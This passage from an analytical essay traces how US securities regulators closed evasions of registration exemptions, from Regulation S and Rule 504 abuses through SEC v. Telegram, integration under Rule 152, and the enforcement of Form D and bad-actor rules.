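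Most of the companies involved were small, and their shares traded mainly or only in the United States. Their affiliates, distributors and offshore investors also took part. Issuers did not always know what was happening, since a fund could sell short without telling them. In *Offshore Offers and Sales*, its 1997 proposal to amend the rule, the SEC explained why the problems were concentrated in American shares. Before 1990, offshore offerings consisted largely of foreign companies' securities and American companies' bonds, and the SEC had modeled much of Regulation S on the precautions lawyers already used for those. Nobody had developed similar precautions for American companies' shares, whose main market was the United States.

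All of these schemes were already illegal, because Regulation S had contained an anti-avoidance rule from the start, like the one in Regulation D. The SEC said in its 1995 release that the schemes broke that rule, but they continued. To enforce an anti-avoidance rule, an agency must find the transaction and prove its purpose. Until November 1996, American companies had no specific duty to report their offshore share sales, so the SEC could not count how many took place.

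The SEC's *Offshore Offers and Sales* (1998) tightened the rules that April, eight years after Regulation S began and nearly three years after the SEC had publicly described the abuses. It made American companies' offshore shares restricted securities, so Rule 144's holding period applied to their buyers. It also extended the 40-day period to one year. Buyers had to certify that they were not Americans or buying for Americans, and agree not to resell or hedge except as the Securities Act allowed. Shares had to carry a legend, and issuers had to refuse to record improper transfers. Reselling the shares abroad no longer removed the restriction. If a buyer paid with a promissory note, the holding period started only once the note was fully enforceable and backed by assets other than the shares, and the buyer had to pay it off before reselling.

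Some companies objected that this would cut them off from foreign capital. The SEC had first proposed a two-year period that would also apply to foreign companies whose shares traded mainly in the United States. It shortened the period to one year. It also left out foreign companies, because it had found no abuse among them and many foreign exchanges would not trade shares that carried a legend. It left out ordinary bonds for similar reasons.

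The SEC did not estimate how many deals were evasive. It estimated that about 500 reporting companies made roughly 550 offshore share sales a year, worth more than $5 billion in total, but those figures include honest offerings. The release lists thirteen enforcement cases between 1992 and 1997. The true number of evasive deals was presumably higher, since the short sales and shell companies made them hard to spot.

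### Freely tradable shares under Rule 504

Rule 504, the exemption for small offerings, originally restricted quick resale. A company could offer shares to the public, and buyers could trade them freely, only if the company first completed a state registration process that gave investors a disclosure document. In 1992 the SEC removed that condition as part of a package to help small businesses raise money. The SEC's chairman, Richard Breeden, called the change one of the package's two most innovative proposals and warned against rules that stifle innovation.

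After the change, a company that did not file SEC reports could raise up to $1 million a year from any number of people. It could advertise, and federal law did not require it to give buyers any particular information. Investors unconnected with the company could resell immediately. The SEC was relying on the states to supervise what it expected to be small, local offerings. Most states required registration for such public offerings, but New York and the District of Columbia did not.

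Fraudsters used the gap to obtain shares for "pump and dump" schemes, as the SEC's *Revision of Rule 504 of Regulation D, the "Seed Capital" Exemption* (1999) recounts. A tiny company sold stock to nominees acting for the organizers, in a place that required no registration. The nominees passed the stock to cooperating brokers, who sold it by phone to strangers at steadily rising prices. When the brokers ran out of shares, they stopped creating demand and the price collapsed. The people they had called lost most or all of their money. Little public information existed about these companies, so victims had almost no way to check the sales pitch.

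The $1 million cap did not protect the public, because it limited only what the company received. If nominees bought a million shares at ten cents a share and brokers then sold them at an average of $5, the public would have paid $5 million for an offering that counted as $100,000 under the rule. The internet worsened the problem by giving supposedly local offerings a national audience.

The law already covered this conduct too. The nominees were underwriters because they had bought shares in order to distribute them, and the price manipulation was fraud. In December 1997, after an undercover investigation by federal prosecutors and the FBI, the SEC brought five civil cases against 58 defendants for manipulating the shares of very small companies. But nominees held the same kind of unrestricted certificate as honest investors, so nothing in the ordinary process of transferring shares would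 have stopped them.

In May 1998 the SEC proposed making all Rule 504 shares restricted. After public comment it chose a narrower change, close to the pre-1992 rule, reasoning that this would stop the abuse without penalizing honest small companies. By default, Rule 504 shares are now restricted and the company may not advertise them. The company can issue freely tradable shares in two ways. It can register the offering in a state that requires a publicly filed disclosure document, and deliver that document to buyers before the sale. Or it can use a state exemption that permits advertising but limits sales to accredited investors.

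The new version took effect in April 1999, nearly seven years after the SEC had removed the original safeguard but only about sixteen months after the mass charges. The SEC probably responded to the charges faster because it had an old rule to return to. It has since raised the annual cap but kept the default restriction on resale.

### Telegram's two-step sale

The third case involved far richer buyers and a company that had done much of the expected paperwork. Telegram's messaging app then had about 300 million monthly users and no revenue. In early 2018 the company raised $1.7 billion by selling rights to 2.9 billion Grams, units of a cryptocurrency it had not yet built. The 175 buyers were investment firms and wealthy individuals. Telegram claimed the Rule 506(c) exemption, filed Form D for both rounds of sales, and had each buyer promise in writing that it was not buying to resell.

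| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 81 | 94 |
| Money raised | $850 million | $850 million |
| Price per Gram | About $0.38 | About $1.33 |
| Limit on resale after delivery | A quarter free after 3 months, the rest in equal parts at 6, 12 and 18 months | None |

Telegram's pricing formula implied a value of about $3.62 per Gram at launch, more than nine times what first-round buyers paid and nearly three times what second-round buyers paid.

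The SEC had contacted Telegram by February 2, 2018, before the company filed its first Form D, so the SEC did not learn of the sale from the form. Telegram went ahead with the second round. On October 11, 2019, with delivery due by the end of that month, the SEC (2019) announced that it had obtained a temporary restraining order. A federal judge in New York, P. Kevin Castel, then had to decide whether to block delivery while the case continued.

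Telegram's defense treated the 2018 purchase agreements and the Grams separately. Telegram accepted that the agreements were securities, but said it had sold them privately to people who could protect their own interests. It argued that the Grams, which would come later, would be a commodity like any other currency because people could spend them. It also said it would not be responsible for what the buyers did with their Grams after launch.

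Castel (2020), in *SEC v. Telegram*, treated the agreements, the delivery and the expected resales as a single scheme. He relied on *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), where the Supreme Court defined an investment contract, a type of security, as a scheme in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from others' efforts. Howey's company had sold plots of orange grove under one contract and offered to tend the trees under another. The Supreme Court read the contracts together because investors were in effect buying a share in a citrus business. Castel took the same approach to Telegram's arrangement and judged it as it stood in 2018, when the parties committed themselves. This ruled out the argument that a Gram would have become something else by delivery.

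Castel accepted that the 175 buyers could fend for themselves, but he concluded that they were underwriters because Telegram had never meant the Grams to stay with them. Telegram wanted to create the first mass-market cryptocurrency, and 58% of the supply was going to these buyers. The currency could reach ordinary users on that scale only if these buyers resold their Grams. Telegram had also given them reasons to sell quickly, through the steep discounts and the absence of any lockup in the second round, and had sought out venture capital firms that would want to cash in.

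That left the written promises. Pryor Cashman's *SEC Wins Preliminary Injunction Barring Distribution of Telegram's Cryptocurrency*, a law firm's note on the ruling, says that Telegram had never asked its buyers to redistribute the Grams. Castel still found that Telegram had not taken the reasonable care that Rule 506(c) requires, because the promises contradicted the economics of the deal. Telegram could raise $1.7 billion only because its buyers expected to resell at a profit. The exemption depended on an effective barrier to resale, and signed promises could not provide one.

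Castel's reasoning did not rule out launching a currency without registration, even though any currency has to circulate. He wrote that a token used by a decentralized community would probably not be a security in itself, and noted that the SEC did not claim Bitcoin was one. Telegram's problem was that it had paid for development by selling investors a discounted stake whose value depended on Telegram's continuing work and on later sales to the public.

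On March 24, 2020, Castel barred Telegram from delivering Grams. About three-quarters of the money had come from outside the United States, and Telegram asked for permission to deliver Grams to those foreign buyers. Castel refused on April 1, noting that the company had not raised the territorial limits of US law when it opposed the injunction. The injunction was preliminary, based on the SEC's likelihood of winning, and the parties settled before any appeals court ruled on it.

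Telegram settled in June 2020, a little over two years after the sales. It agreed to return $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty (SEC, *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty*, 2020). The judgment set the exact sum to be returned at $1.224 billion, with credit for whatever Telegram repaid to buyers (EWDN, *Telegram agrees to return $1.2 billion to investors and pay $18.5 million*). Telegram did not admit wrongdoing.

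The penalty was about 1% of the money raised, but losing the financing cost Telegram far more. By January 2020 it had already spent $405 million on the blockchain and its messaging app. The buyers bore part of the loss, since Telegram was to return 72% of what they had paid. But the SEC had acted before any Grams reached the public, whereas in the Regulation S and Rule 504 schemes ordinary investors had usually bought by the time it stepped in. The SEC didn't need to amend a rule this time, because the underwriter definition already covered a two-step sale to the public.

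### What the waiting costs

Long holding periods make it more expensive to raise money. Investors who cannot sell when bad news arrives or a personal emergency comes up ask for a lower price. Two studies that the SEC cited in 1998 found average discounts on restricted shares of 20% and 34% during the 1980s, when holders had to wait at least two years. A company that sells at a 20% discount has to issue shares with a market value of $12.5 million to raise $10 million, and the extra shares dilute the existing owners.

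Only part of that discount compensates buyers for the wait before they can resell. Buyers of a private placement also want compensation for investigating the company, monitoring it and tying up a large sum in it, and companies that sell this way are often in poor financial shape. Several studies have tried to isolate the discount due to the resale restriction, and their average estimates ranged from 7% to 20%, according to the SEC's 2007 review.

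This was the main argument for halving the holding period in 2008 for securities of companies that file reports with the SEC. More than half of US public companies had at least one resale reported on Form 144 each year, and these sales came to over $71 billion in 2006, so even a small saving could matter. Supporters expected smaller companies to gain most. The SEC also hoped that cheaper private placements would let some companies avoid issuing costly bonds that convert into very large numbers of new shares. NASAA, the state regulators' association, and the law professor Marc Steinberg opposed the change.

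The evidence that shortening the wait would reduce the discount was theoretical. A 1995 model by the economist Francis Longstaff sets an upper limit on what the ability to sell could be worth. In that model, cutting the restriction from two years to one lowers the limit by about 30%, and cutting it from one year to 180 days lowers it by about another 30%. If actual discounts moved in the same proportion, a 20% discount would fall to 14% after one such cut, and the company in the earlier example would need to issue about $11.6 million of stock instead of $12.5 million. The SEC had already shortened Rule 144's holding period once, ten years earlier, but it said it knew of no empirical study of how that had affected discounts.

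The offshore deals of the 1990s fit this account badly. Their shares were restricted for only 40 days, yet the average discount was 22%, about as large as the lower of the two estimates for shares restricted for two years. The offshore sellers may have been weaker companies. Some of the discount may also have been a fee for bringing shares back into the United States, which is how the SEC had explained the most extreme cases. Either way, the size of a discount is a poor guide to how much a company would save from a shorter holding period.

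The SEC kept the one-year wait for securities of companies that file no reports, because buyers have less information about those companies. It also kept a two-year wait for privately placed debt that bankers pool to back new securities sold to the public. Under a six-month rule, private debt could have reached ordinary investors much sooner through such pools, without anyone registering the original securities.

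Investors can still use hedging to satisfy Rule 144 without bearing the risk that the holding period is meant to show they have taken. They can keep restricted shares for the full six months while using short sales or options to pass the risk of a price fall to someone else. The SEC recognized in 2007 that a shorter holding period would make such hedging cheaper, and proposed to pause the period while an investor was hedged. Several commenters replied that this would make it harder for companies to raise capital, and the SEC left the provision out of the final rule.

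## Integration: when separate offerings count as one

Resale limits govern what buyers do after a private sale, but an issuer can also reach the public directly by dividing one large offering into several small ones. Suppose a company wants to sell shares to 90 of its customers, none of them accredited. Rule 506(b) allows at most 35 such buyers, so the company can't sell to all 90 in one unregistered offering. But if it sells to 30 in January, 30 in February and 30 in March, and each month's sales count as a separate offering, it raises the same money from the same people without exceeding the limit.

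The doctrine of integration prevents this. Where it applies, nominally separate offerings count as one, and an exemption has to cover the combined offering. The idea dates from December 1933, when the Federal Trade Commission administered the new Securities Act because the SEC did not yet exist. Allison Herren Lee (2020), in *Statement by Commissioner Lee on Amendments to the Exempt Offering Framework*, quoted a 1962 release in which the SEC told issuers that they could not pick one part of a series of transactions "the sum total of which is really one offering" and call that part private.

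Some cases are easy to decide. Quimbee's summary of *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Murphy* describes a company, Intertie, that financed cable television systems through about 30 limited partnerships. Each partnership raised an average of about $250,000 from about 13 people, which looks like a private offering, but together they raised roughly $7.5 million from more than 400 investors. The SEC sued in 1975, arguing that Intertie had made one large public offering, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1980.

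### Five factors and no weights

In releases from 1961 and 1962, the SEC listed five factors for deciding whether separate offerings count as one. It said that any one or more of them could be decisive, but didn't explain how to weigh them.

For example, suppose a robotics company sells $2 million of common shares to 30 non-accredited buyers on February 28, 2015, to pay for a prototype. On June 10 it sells $3 million of notes that holders can convert into common shares to 25 other non-accredited buyers, to lease a factory. Each sale is within the limit of 35 non-accredited buyers, but together they have 55.

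| Factor | Case for one offering | Case for two offerings |
|---|---|---|
| Single plan of financing | The business plan always had a factory following the prototype | The board chose to build a factory only after the prototype worked |
| Same class of security | The notes convert into common shares | A note is a debt until its holder converts it |
| Same time | The sales were less than four months apart | The first sale had closed 102 days before the second began |
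| Same type of consideration | Everyone paid cash | None |
| Same general purpose | Both sales paid for bringing one robot to market | One paid for research and the other for production |

One lawyer could conclude that all five factors favor integration, while another could count only the fact that both sales were for cash, as most offerings are. Their conclusions depend largely on how broadly they describe the company's plan and purpose. If a court later agrees with the first lawyer, both sales lose the Rule 506(b) exemption. Unless another exemption covers them, the buyers can then demand back their $5 million, which the company has probably already spent.

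Skadden's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Exempt Offering Framework* (2020), a law firm's briefing, said companies were unsure how to structure their offerings because there was no single standard or bright line. But a committee of the Maryland State Bar Association told the SEC that it knew of no significant problems in applying the five factors, according to the summary of public comments in *Facilitating Capital Formation and Expanding Investment Opportunities* (2021), the SEC release that replaced the test. That may be because cautious companies avoided doubtful cases. A company that postpones its second sale to be safe never tests the doctrine in court, but it still has to wait to raise the money.

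### From six months to 30 days

In 1982, Regulation D gave companies a firmer rule that sales made more than six months before a Regulation D offering began, or more than six months after it ended, would not count as part of it. The robotics company could have removed the doubt by delaying its June sale until the end of August. The five factors still applied to sales within the six-month limits.

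Over the next four decades the SEC added different tests for particular combinations of offerings. In 2007, for example, it said that a company with a registration statement on file for a public offering could still sell shares privately under an exemption if the buyers had not come through the registration statement but, say, through an existing relationship with the company. In *Statement by Chairman Clayton on Harmonizing, Simplifying and Improving the Exempt Offering*, Clayton (2020) said that each step in building the exemptions had made sense at the time but that the result was a "complex patchwork".

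The SEC, which Jay Clayton then chaired, voted in November 2020 to put all of integration into one new rule, Rule 152, which took effect on March 15, 2021. The vote was 3 to 2, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Adopts Amendments Harmonizing the Exempt Offering Framework*. The rule has four safe harbors:

- Offerings more than 30 days apart do not count as one, though an issuer that has advertised must meet a further condition before it makes an unadvertised sale.
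- Offshore sales under Regulation S and sales to staff under Rule 701 or an employee benefit plan stay separate from other offerings, even simultaneous ones.
- A registered offering stays separate from a completed private sale that the issuer did not advertise. If the issuer did advertise the earlier sale, it must wait 30 days unless it sold only to institutions.
- An exempt offering that permits advertising stays separate from any offering that the issuer has already finished.

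The last two safe harbors depend on the order of the sales. A company that finishes a private sale before it starts advertising can't have found the private buyers through the advertisements. If the advertising came first, it could have attracted those buyers, which is why the first safe harbor has its extra condition.

If none of the safe harbors fits, a general principle now applies instead of the five factors. The issuer must establish, on the particular facts, that each offering either is registered or qualifies for its own exemption.

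Cutting the gap between offerings from six months to 30 days would, on its own, have let a company run a new Rule 506(b) offering every month, each with 35 new non-accredited buyers, and reach 420 of them in a year. The SEC therefore changed Rule 506(b) so that the limit of 35 covers all of a company's sales under that rule in any 90-day period. That allows roughly 140 non-accredited buyers a year, still about twice as many as a company could reach with two offerings six months apart. Under the new rules, the robotics company's June sale would be safe. The company could have started it at the end of March under the 30-day rule alone, but the 90-day limit would have made it wait until about the end of May.

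This limit on the number of buyers partly replaces the older integration analysis. Buyers in separate sales count toward the same total, so nobody has to decide whether the sales were part of one plan. Rule 504 similarly caps the money raised over 12 months.

### The dissents

Lee, one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule, thought the general principle was empty because every sale of securities already has to be registered or exempt. In her view, the SEC had stopped asking whether separate offerings were really the same one, and had left the doctrine "hollow but for a requirement to wait 30 days between offerings". The Maryland lawyers had proposed keeping that question. A regulator would first decide whether the offerings were functionally one, then check whether the combined offering qualified for an exemption.

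The state regulators' association NASAA also feared that a 30-day safe harbor would leave the integration rules with no effect, and it was among several commenters who wanted 90 days. The SEC replied that 30 days was enough because information now spreads electronically and much faster than in 1982, so later events would soon dilute the effect of an earlier offer. The Consumer Federation of America had already objected to that reasoning. It argued that news about small private companies had not sped up as it had for public companies, and that the SEC had itself rejected a 30-day period for Regulation D as recently as 2007.

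The Federation had the stronger argument. Faster news might help investors tell offerings apart, but it has little to do with whether the issuer planned both from the start. A company that knows in January how much money it needs for the year can schedule a sale every five weeks and meet the waiting period each time.

Critics also expected the change to discourage companies from going public. The SEC thought the effect on registered offerings would be marginal, because typical users of Regulation D are far too small to register. The median offering between 2009 and 2019 raised $1.5 million, the median issuer was two years old, and the average offering had ten investors. These figures are weak evidence about the few large companies that could go public and choose not to. The SEC also suggested that the added certainty might encourage some companies to register, since they could now plan a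 private sale and a public one close together.

Caroline Crenshaw, the other dissenter, predicted larger and more frequent private offerings. Her statement also quoted the SEC's expectation that the integration changes would have limited effects on most private companies, which raise money from accredited investors without advertising. Because Rule 506(b) has no cap on accredited buyers, a company that sells only to them gains nothing by splitting an offering. The SEC estimated that only 4.45% to 9% of Rule 506(b) offerings in 2019, excluding investment funds, involved non-accredited buyers or were open to them. Lee could therefore be right that the SEC had left little of the doctrine in place, even if the changes had little effect on most issuers.

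### Experience since 2021

Growth in private offerings since the rule took effect can't show whether companies are splitting them more often. Companies made more than 34,000 Regulation D offerings in 2025, but interest rates, the supply of venture capital and the business cycle all affect that number. Some offerings also go unreported, and a company that doesn't file the notice, Form D, can still keep the exemption. Lee cited SEC staff work suggesting that companies fail to file it for as much as 10% of the offerings that could use Regulation D.

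In *Integration*, a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, Jenkins (2025) called the single rule a big relief for most issuers but reported that two practitioners, Stan Keller and Richard Leisner, had complained about the extra condition on unadvertised sales. For each buyer, the issuer must reasonably believe either that it did not find the buyer through advertising or that it had a "substantive" relationship with the buyer before the sale began. A relationship is substantive if the issuer, or someone acting for it, has enough information to evaluate the buyer's finances and sophistication and has done so.

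The condition has no time limit. Suppose an engineer answers a company's advertisement for a Rule 506(c) offering in 2023 but doesn't invest. Two years later the company runs a Rule 506(b) offering without advertising it, and she buys. Unless the company formed a substantive relationship with her in between, it can lose the exemption for every buyer in the deal because of her purchase. Companies that sell through brokers rarely have this problem, because the broker's relationship with a client satisfies the condition. Leisner said that his smaller clients usually can't attract a broker, and called the rule "a trap for the unwary". He and Keller asked the SEC to add a cooling-off period after which earlier advertising would no longer matter.

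The SEC may make further changes to simplify exempt offering pathways. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) gives October 2026 as the target date for a proposal, but describes such dates as aspirational. The proposals the SEC issued on September 30 mainly concerned advisers' performance fees and the structure of regulated funds, and did not include changes to integration.

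### Counting shareholders

A similar problem arises in securities law when counting shareholders. Since 1964, a company that has never sold shares to the public has had to file regular reports with the SEC once its assets and number of shareholders exceed certain thresholds. For decades the shareholder threshold was 500 holders of record, meaning the names on the company's list of owners. These names are easy to count, but there can be far fewer of them than people with money at stake. Under the SEC's Rule 12g5-1, a partnership or trust generally counts as one holder, however many investors are behind it.

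Facebook was approaching 500 holders when Goldman Sachs and the Russian firm Digital Sky Technologies invested $500 million in it around the end of 2010, at a valuation of $50 billion. Goldman then planned to raise up to $1.5 billion more from its wealthy clients through a special purpose vehicle, an entity that would exist only to hold Facebook shares. The minimum investment was reportedly $2 million, so the vehicle could have had as many as 750 investors while adding only one holder to Facebook's list of owners.

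Under Rule 12g5-1, if the issuer knows, or has reason to know, that the form of holding is "used primarily to circumvent" the reporting requirement, the people behind the vehicle count individually. It was debatable whether Goldman's plan met that description. The vehicle alone could have put Facebook over the limit if its investors had counted separately. But banks often pool clients' money for ordinary reasons, such as collecting fees and sparing the company hundreds of small shareholders, and the clause applies only if circumvention is the main purpose. Facebook also said that it had expected to pass 500 holders during 2011 anyway, though it said so after the criticism had begun.

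The clause was never tested. In mid-January 2011 Goldman withdrew the offer from its American clients, saying that the intense press coverage might be incompatible with a private placement, which sellers could not advertise at the time. Its foreign clients invested $1 billion. Facebook said it would begin public reporting by the end of April 2012, and it sold shares to the public that May.

In April 2012 Congress raised the threshold to 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors, and excluded employees who had received their shares as pay from the count. The law still counts holders of record, so a vehicle with hundreds of investors can count as one holder. Congress also asked the SEC whether it needed new powers to enforce the clause on circumvention. In October the agency's staff answered that its existing powers were enough.

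### Anti-avoidance clauses

Rule 152 opens with a clause of the same kind. An issuer can't use the rule to avoid integration if its transactions technically meet every condition but are part of a scheme to evade registration. The wording is standard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Private resales of securities to institutions* (2022) has nearly the same sentence for Rule 144A, and according to the law firm O'Melveny, every safe harbor that Rule 152 replaced had such a clause too. The SEC first proposed applying the clause only to the four safe harbors, then extended it to the whole rule at the Maryland lawyers' suggestion. It also relied on the clause in answering critics who feared that companies would advertise one offering to find buyers for another.

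The five-factor test can reach arrangements that nobody foresaw, because it depends on what the offerings have in common instead of how the issuer has labeled them. That also makes it hard for an honest company to predict the result. A fixed waiting period is predictable, but an evader knows exactly how long to wait. Adding a clause about purpose to the waiting period is meant to combine the benefits of both. Companies with ordinary business reasons for two sales can rely on the waiting period, while someone who splits an offering to escape registration can't be sure that waiting will be enough.

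The clause brings back some uncertainty, however. Carlton Fields' *SEC Deep-Sixes Offering Integration Test*, another law firm's note, welcomed Rule 152 but called the clause enigmatic. Every company that waits 31 days does so partly because of the rule, and that can't be what the SEC means by a scheme. The SEC declined to say which facts matter under the rule's general principle. When the clause applies, the offerings are subject to integration again, but the SEC has abolished the five factors that used to decide whether offerings belonged together, and the clause doesn't supply a replacement. A court would presumably go back to something like them, and one commenter who supported the new rule suggested that the old test might remain useful in limited situations.

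Rule 12g5-1 is better drafted in this respect. It specifies that if the clause applies, the company counts the people behind the vehicle. It also specifies whose knowledge matters and how large a part circumvention must play. A clause in an AI statute about splitting one training effort into several runs would need the same details.

Some commenters wanted the SEC to judge offerings by the issuer's purpose alone. CrowdCheck, a firm that advises on online securities offerings, preferred to abolish integration and keep only a general rule against evasion. That would have freed honest companies from waiting periods, but a similar clause in Regulation S had failed to stop the abuses of the 1990s. John R. Clarke proposed replacing integration with a filing describing all of an issuer's past and current offerings, registered or exempt. The SEC didn't adopt the idea, though the filing would have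 let anyone checking for a scheme see all the offerings together.

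## How securities exemptions are enforced

Issuers already file Form D, a much less detailed version of the filing Clarke proposed. It lists the issuer, its executives and promoters, the exemption claimed, the amount the issuer hopes to raise and the amount sold so far. Because the form is due 15 days after the first sale, the SEC usually learns of a private offering only after some buyers have paid. No official approves the offering, so most enforcement comes afterwards, and much of it is left to buyers, brokers and state regulators.

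### A notice that issuers can skip

When Regulation D began in 1982, filing Form D was a condition of the exemption. The SEC dropped that condition in 1989, and Securities Law Blog's *SEC Enforcement Actions For Late Form D Filings* (2025) quotes guidance from 2009 confirming the change. An issuer that doesn't file now breaks a rule, but its sale remains legal. This is reasonable, because otherwise one missed deadline would entitle every buyer in a sound deal to a refund.

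For years the SEC did little with the forms it received. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Small Business Regulation D Exemption Process* (2004) found that about 17,000 arrived in fiscal 2003 and that staff did not review them systematically. The form did not include the date of the first sale, so nobody could tell from it whether the issuer had met the deadline. The auditors took 18 registration statements, which must list a company's recent private sales, and looked for the matching forms. In 16 of them, at least one Regulation D sale appeared to have no form. The SEC had both sets of documents, but its reviewers were not comparing them. The result is not an estimate of how often issuers fail to file, because the auditors chose the sample by judgment and a company with ten sales would fail the test by missing one form.

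Electronic filing later made a better estimate possible. For the SEC's *Amendments to Regulation D, Form D and Rule 156* (2013), agency economists checked whether private offerings that appeared in other records also had a Form D. Investment advisers must report the private funds they manage, and brokers must send FINRA the documents for some of the private offerings they sell. The economists found no Form D for up to 11% of 18,276 funds and up to 9% of the offerings in 366 broker filings.

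Misspelled names and offerings made under other exemptions push those figures up. But both samples include only offerings that involved a regulated firm, and only about a fifth of Rule 506 offerings had one. For the rest, Form D is often the only public record, so no other record would show that it is missing. Brokers' filings still cover only a small share of offerings. According to FINRA's *Private Placement Information*, brokers filed 7,838 private placements between 2023 and 2025, while issuers reported 98,839 Regulation D offerings to the SEC.

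In the same 2013 release, the SEC proposed to require the form 15 days before an issuer started advertising, and a second one when the offering closed. Issuers that failed to file would have lost access to Rule 506 until a year after they filed the missing forms. State regulators and consumer groups wanted the SEC to go further and make filing a condition of the new exemption for advertised offerings. The SEC never adopted its proposal.

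The SEC almost never enforced the existing duty to file Form D until December 20, 2024, when it settled with three firms over missing or late forms. It did not accuse any of them of fraud. The law firm Foley (2025) wrote that the private equity industry had commonly understood that the SEC would not bring a case over Form D alone. Shu Firm's *Don't Forget Form D* lists penalties of $60,000 for the investment adviser GRID 202, $195,000 for the financial technology company Pipe Technologies, and $175,000 for the fantasy sports company Underdog Sports. The offerings totaled nearly $300 million, according to BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Actions for Failure to File Form D* (2025), so the penalties were about 0.14% of that amount.

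These cases were unusually easy to prove because all three firms conceded that they had solicited the public, which ruled out section 4(a)(2), the statutory exemption for private sales. As Mondaq's *SEC Brings Enforcement Actions for Failures to Timely File Form D* explains, their sales could be legal only under Regulation D, which requires companies to file Form D. A company that sold to a few rich investors without soliciting the public can argue that it relied on section 4(a)(2) and did not have to file.

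The cases may also be a one-off. In its results for the year to September, the SEC (2026) said it was concentrating on "serious and consequential violations" such as fraud and market manipulation. A late form that harmed no investor is unlikely to fit that description.

### The buyer's right to a refund

Section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act is a far bigger threat to an honest issuer. It gives a buyer in an illegal unregistered sale a right to rescission, which means returning the securities and recovering the price with interest, less any income received. The buyer only has to show that the company sold the securities without registering them, and the company must then prove that an exemption applied. The buyer doesn't have to prove that the company lied or that the missing registration contributed to the loss.

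Suppose a startup raises $5 million from 50 people under Rule 506(b), and one of its founders advertised the shares online, which breaks a condition of the exemption. Eight months later the product fails and the shares fall to a fifth of their purchase price. All 50 buyers can now demand their full price back, including those who never saw the advertisement. If the shares had risen, nobody would have sued. In effect, the mistake gave every buyer a free option to sell the shares back at the original price for a year, the usual time limit for these claims.

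The risk of refund claims leads issuers to police themselves without direct SEC supervision. These claims arrive when the company is short of money, and a new investor's lawyers will want to know whether any are possible before their client invests. A company that later goes public must list its recent unregistered sales and the exemptions it claimed, so an old mistake can resurface years after the sale. Paying a lawyer to do the offering properly is often cheaper than dealing with a mistake later.

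A remedy this severe would be hard to justify for every mistake. Rule 508, which the SEC added in 1989, preserves the exemption against a particular buyer's claim if the issuer can show that the broken condition was not directly meant to protect that buyer, that the failure was insignificant to the offering as a whole, and that the issuer made a reasonable, good-faith attempt to comply with all the requirements. If one of 20 non-accredited buyers receives the required disclosure document too late, that buyer may still get a refund, but the issuer has a good defense against claims from the other 19.

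Some failures always count as significant: advertising an offering that may not be advertised, exceeding the dollar cap in Rule 504, and selling to more than 35 non-accredited buyers under Rule 506(b). Rule 508 therefore does not excuse the founder's advertisement. The SEC can also still bring a case over a mistake that Rule 508 excuses in a private lawsuit.

Rescission, the investor's legal right to a refund, does little for victims of outright fraud, because the seller has usually spent the money. NASAA (2025) describes a Maryland case in which Prosperity Partners and related firms sold at least $25 million of notes and shares to at least 585 non-accredited investors, mostly from Nigerian and Cameroonian immigrant communities. The firms promised 6% a month, which would double an investment in a year, and then filed for bankruptcy.

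### Barring bad actors

Disqualification removes access to an exemption before the next sale. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to bar "felons and other 'bad actors'" from Rule 506, and the SEC adopted the rule in July 2013, the same day it allowed advertising under Rule 506(c). Securities-related convictions, court injunctions and certain regulatory orders are disqualifying, mostly for five to ten years.

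The rule applies to the issuer, its directors, executive officers and promoters, holders of at least 20% of its voting shares, and anyone it pays to find buyers. A company with a clean record can therefore lose its exemption because of one disqualified salesman. It keeps the exemption only if it did not know of the problem and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. Issuers therefore send questionnaires to everyone the rule covers, doing background checks that the SEC does not have the staff to do. Offenses from before the rule took effect do not disqualify anyone, but the issuer must disclose them to buyers.

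It is hard to say how many offenders the bad actor rule has kept out, because those who stay away file nothing. According to Free Writings' *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business Capital Formation* (2026), many investment banks have responded to the rule by encouraging companies to rely on section 4(a)(2) for the private placements the banks sell. That exemption has no such rule and requires no Form D, so some offerings have moved out of public view.

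The SEC can also waive disqualification, which matters most to large firms. Cooley's *The Nuts & Bolts of Settling with SEC’s Enforcement* gives the example of a company that settles a case over a false SEC filing, accepts an injunction, and then cannot use Regulation D for five years unless the SEC grants a waiver. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Resets Stated Waiver Policy* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Chairman Paul Atkins restored a policy of considering settlements and waivers together, so that a firm knows the full consequences before it agrees. This is fairer to the firm and probably produces quicker settlements, but it also makes a protection for future investors part of the negotiation.

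A separate provision, Rule 507, disqualifies issuers that a court has enjoined for failing to file Form D. Lawyers disagree about its reach. Securities Law Blog concluded that the three firms in the December 2024 cases can no longer use Regulation D without a waiver, but that seems wrong because the firms settled administrative orders issued by the SEC and were not enjoined by a court. On this reading, an issuer that is caught ignoring the form can pay a modest penalty and immediately use the same exemption again.

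### Fraud rules still apply

The ban on fraud covers exempt sales too, so the SEC can sue a dishonest seller without proving that the seller broke a condition of the exemption. Several recent cases involved shares in well-known private companies. *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026* (Randall, 2026) describes charges against Meyer Global Management, a fund adviser accused of defrauding investors over securities in SpaceX and other companies that had not yet gone public. The SEC also accused Andrew Spaventa, who ran a high-pressure telephone sales operation, of defrauding retail investors of $74 million by offering such shares with hidden fees.

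Fraud liability is a useful minimum safeguard because it applies whichever exemption a seller uses, but it doesn't replace disclosure. A company that tells accredited buyers almost nothing may have committed no fraud, since the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main ban on misleading statements. A buyer who sues under that ban must also prove that the seller acted knowingly or recklessly, which requires evidence that a private company has never had to publish.

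The lack of published information also makes fraud in private offerings harder to measure. The SEC cited research on 3,297 initial public offerings between 1995 and 2007, about 3% of which led to allegations of fraud over the offering itself. It had no equivalent rate for private offerings. If a study found a lower rate for them, that might only be because private companies publish fewer statements to check.

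### The states after 1996

Before 1996, a company selling shares privately in a dozen states might have needed to register, or find an exemption, in each one. Some state regulators could reject an offering they considered unfair, however fully the company described it. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act ended that power over Rule 506 offerings. States can still prosecute fraud, and most require a copy of Form D and a fee. Some also fine late filers, and according to Bressler, another law firm, they were doing this long before the SEC brought its cases.

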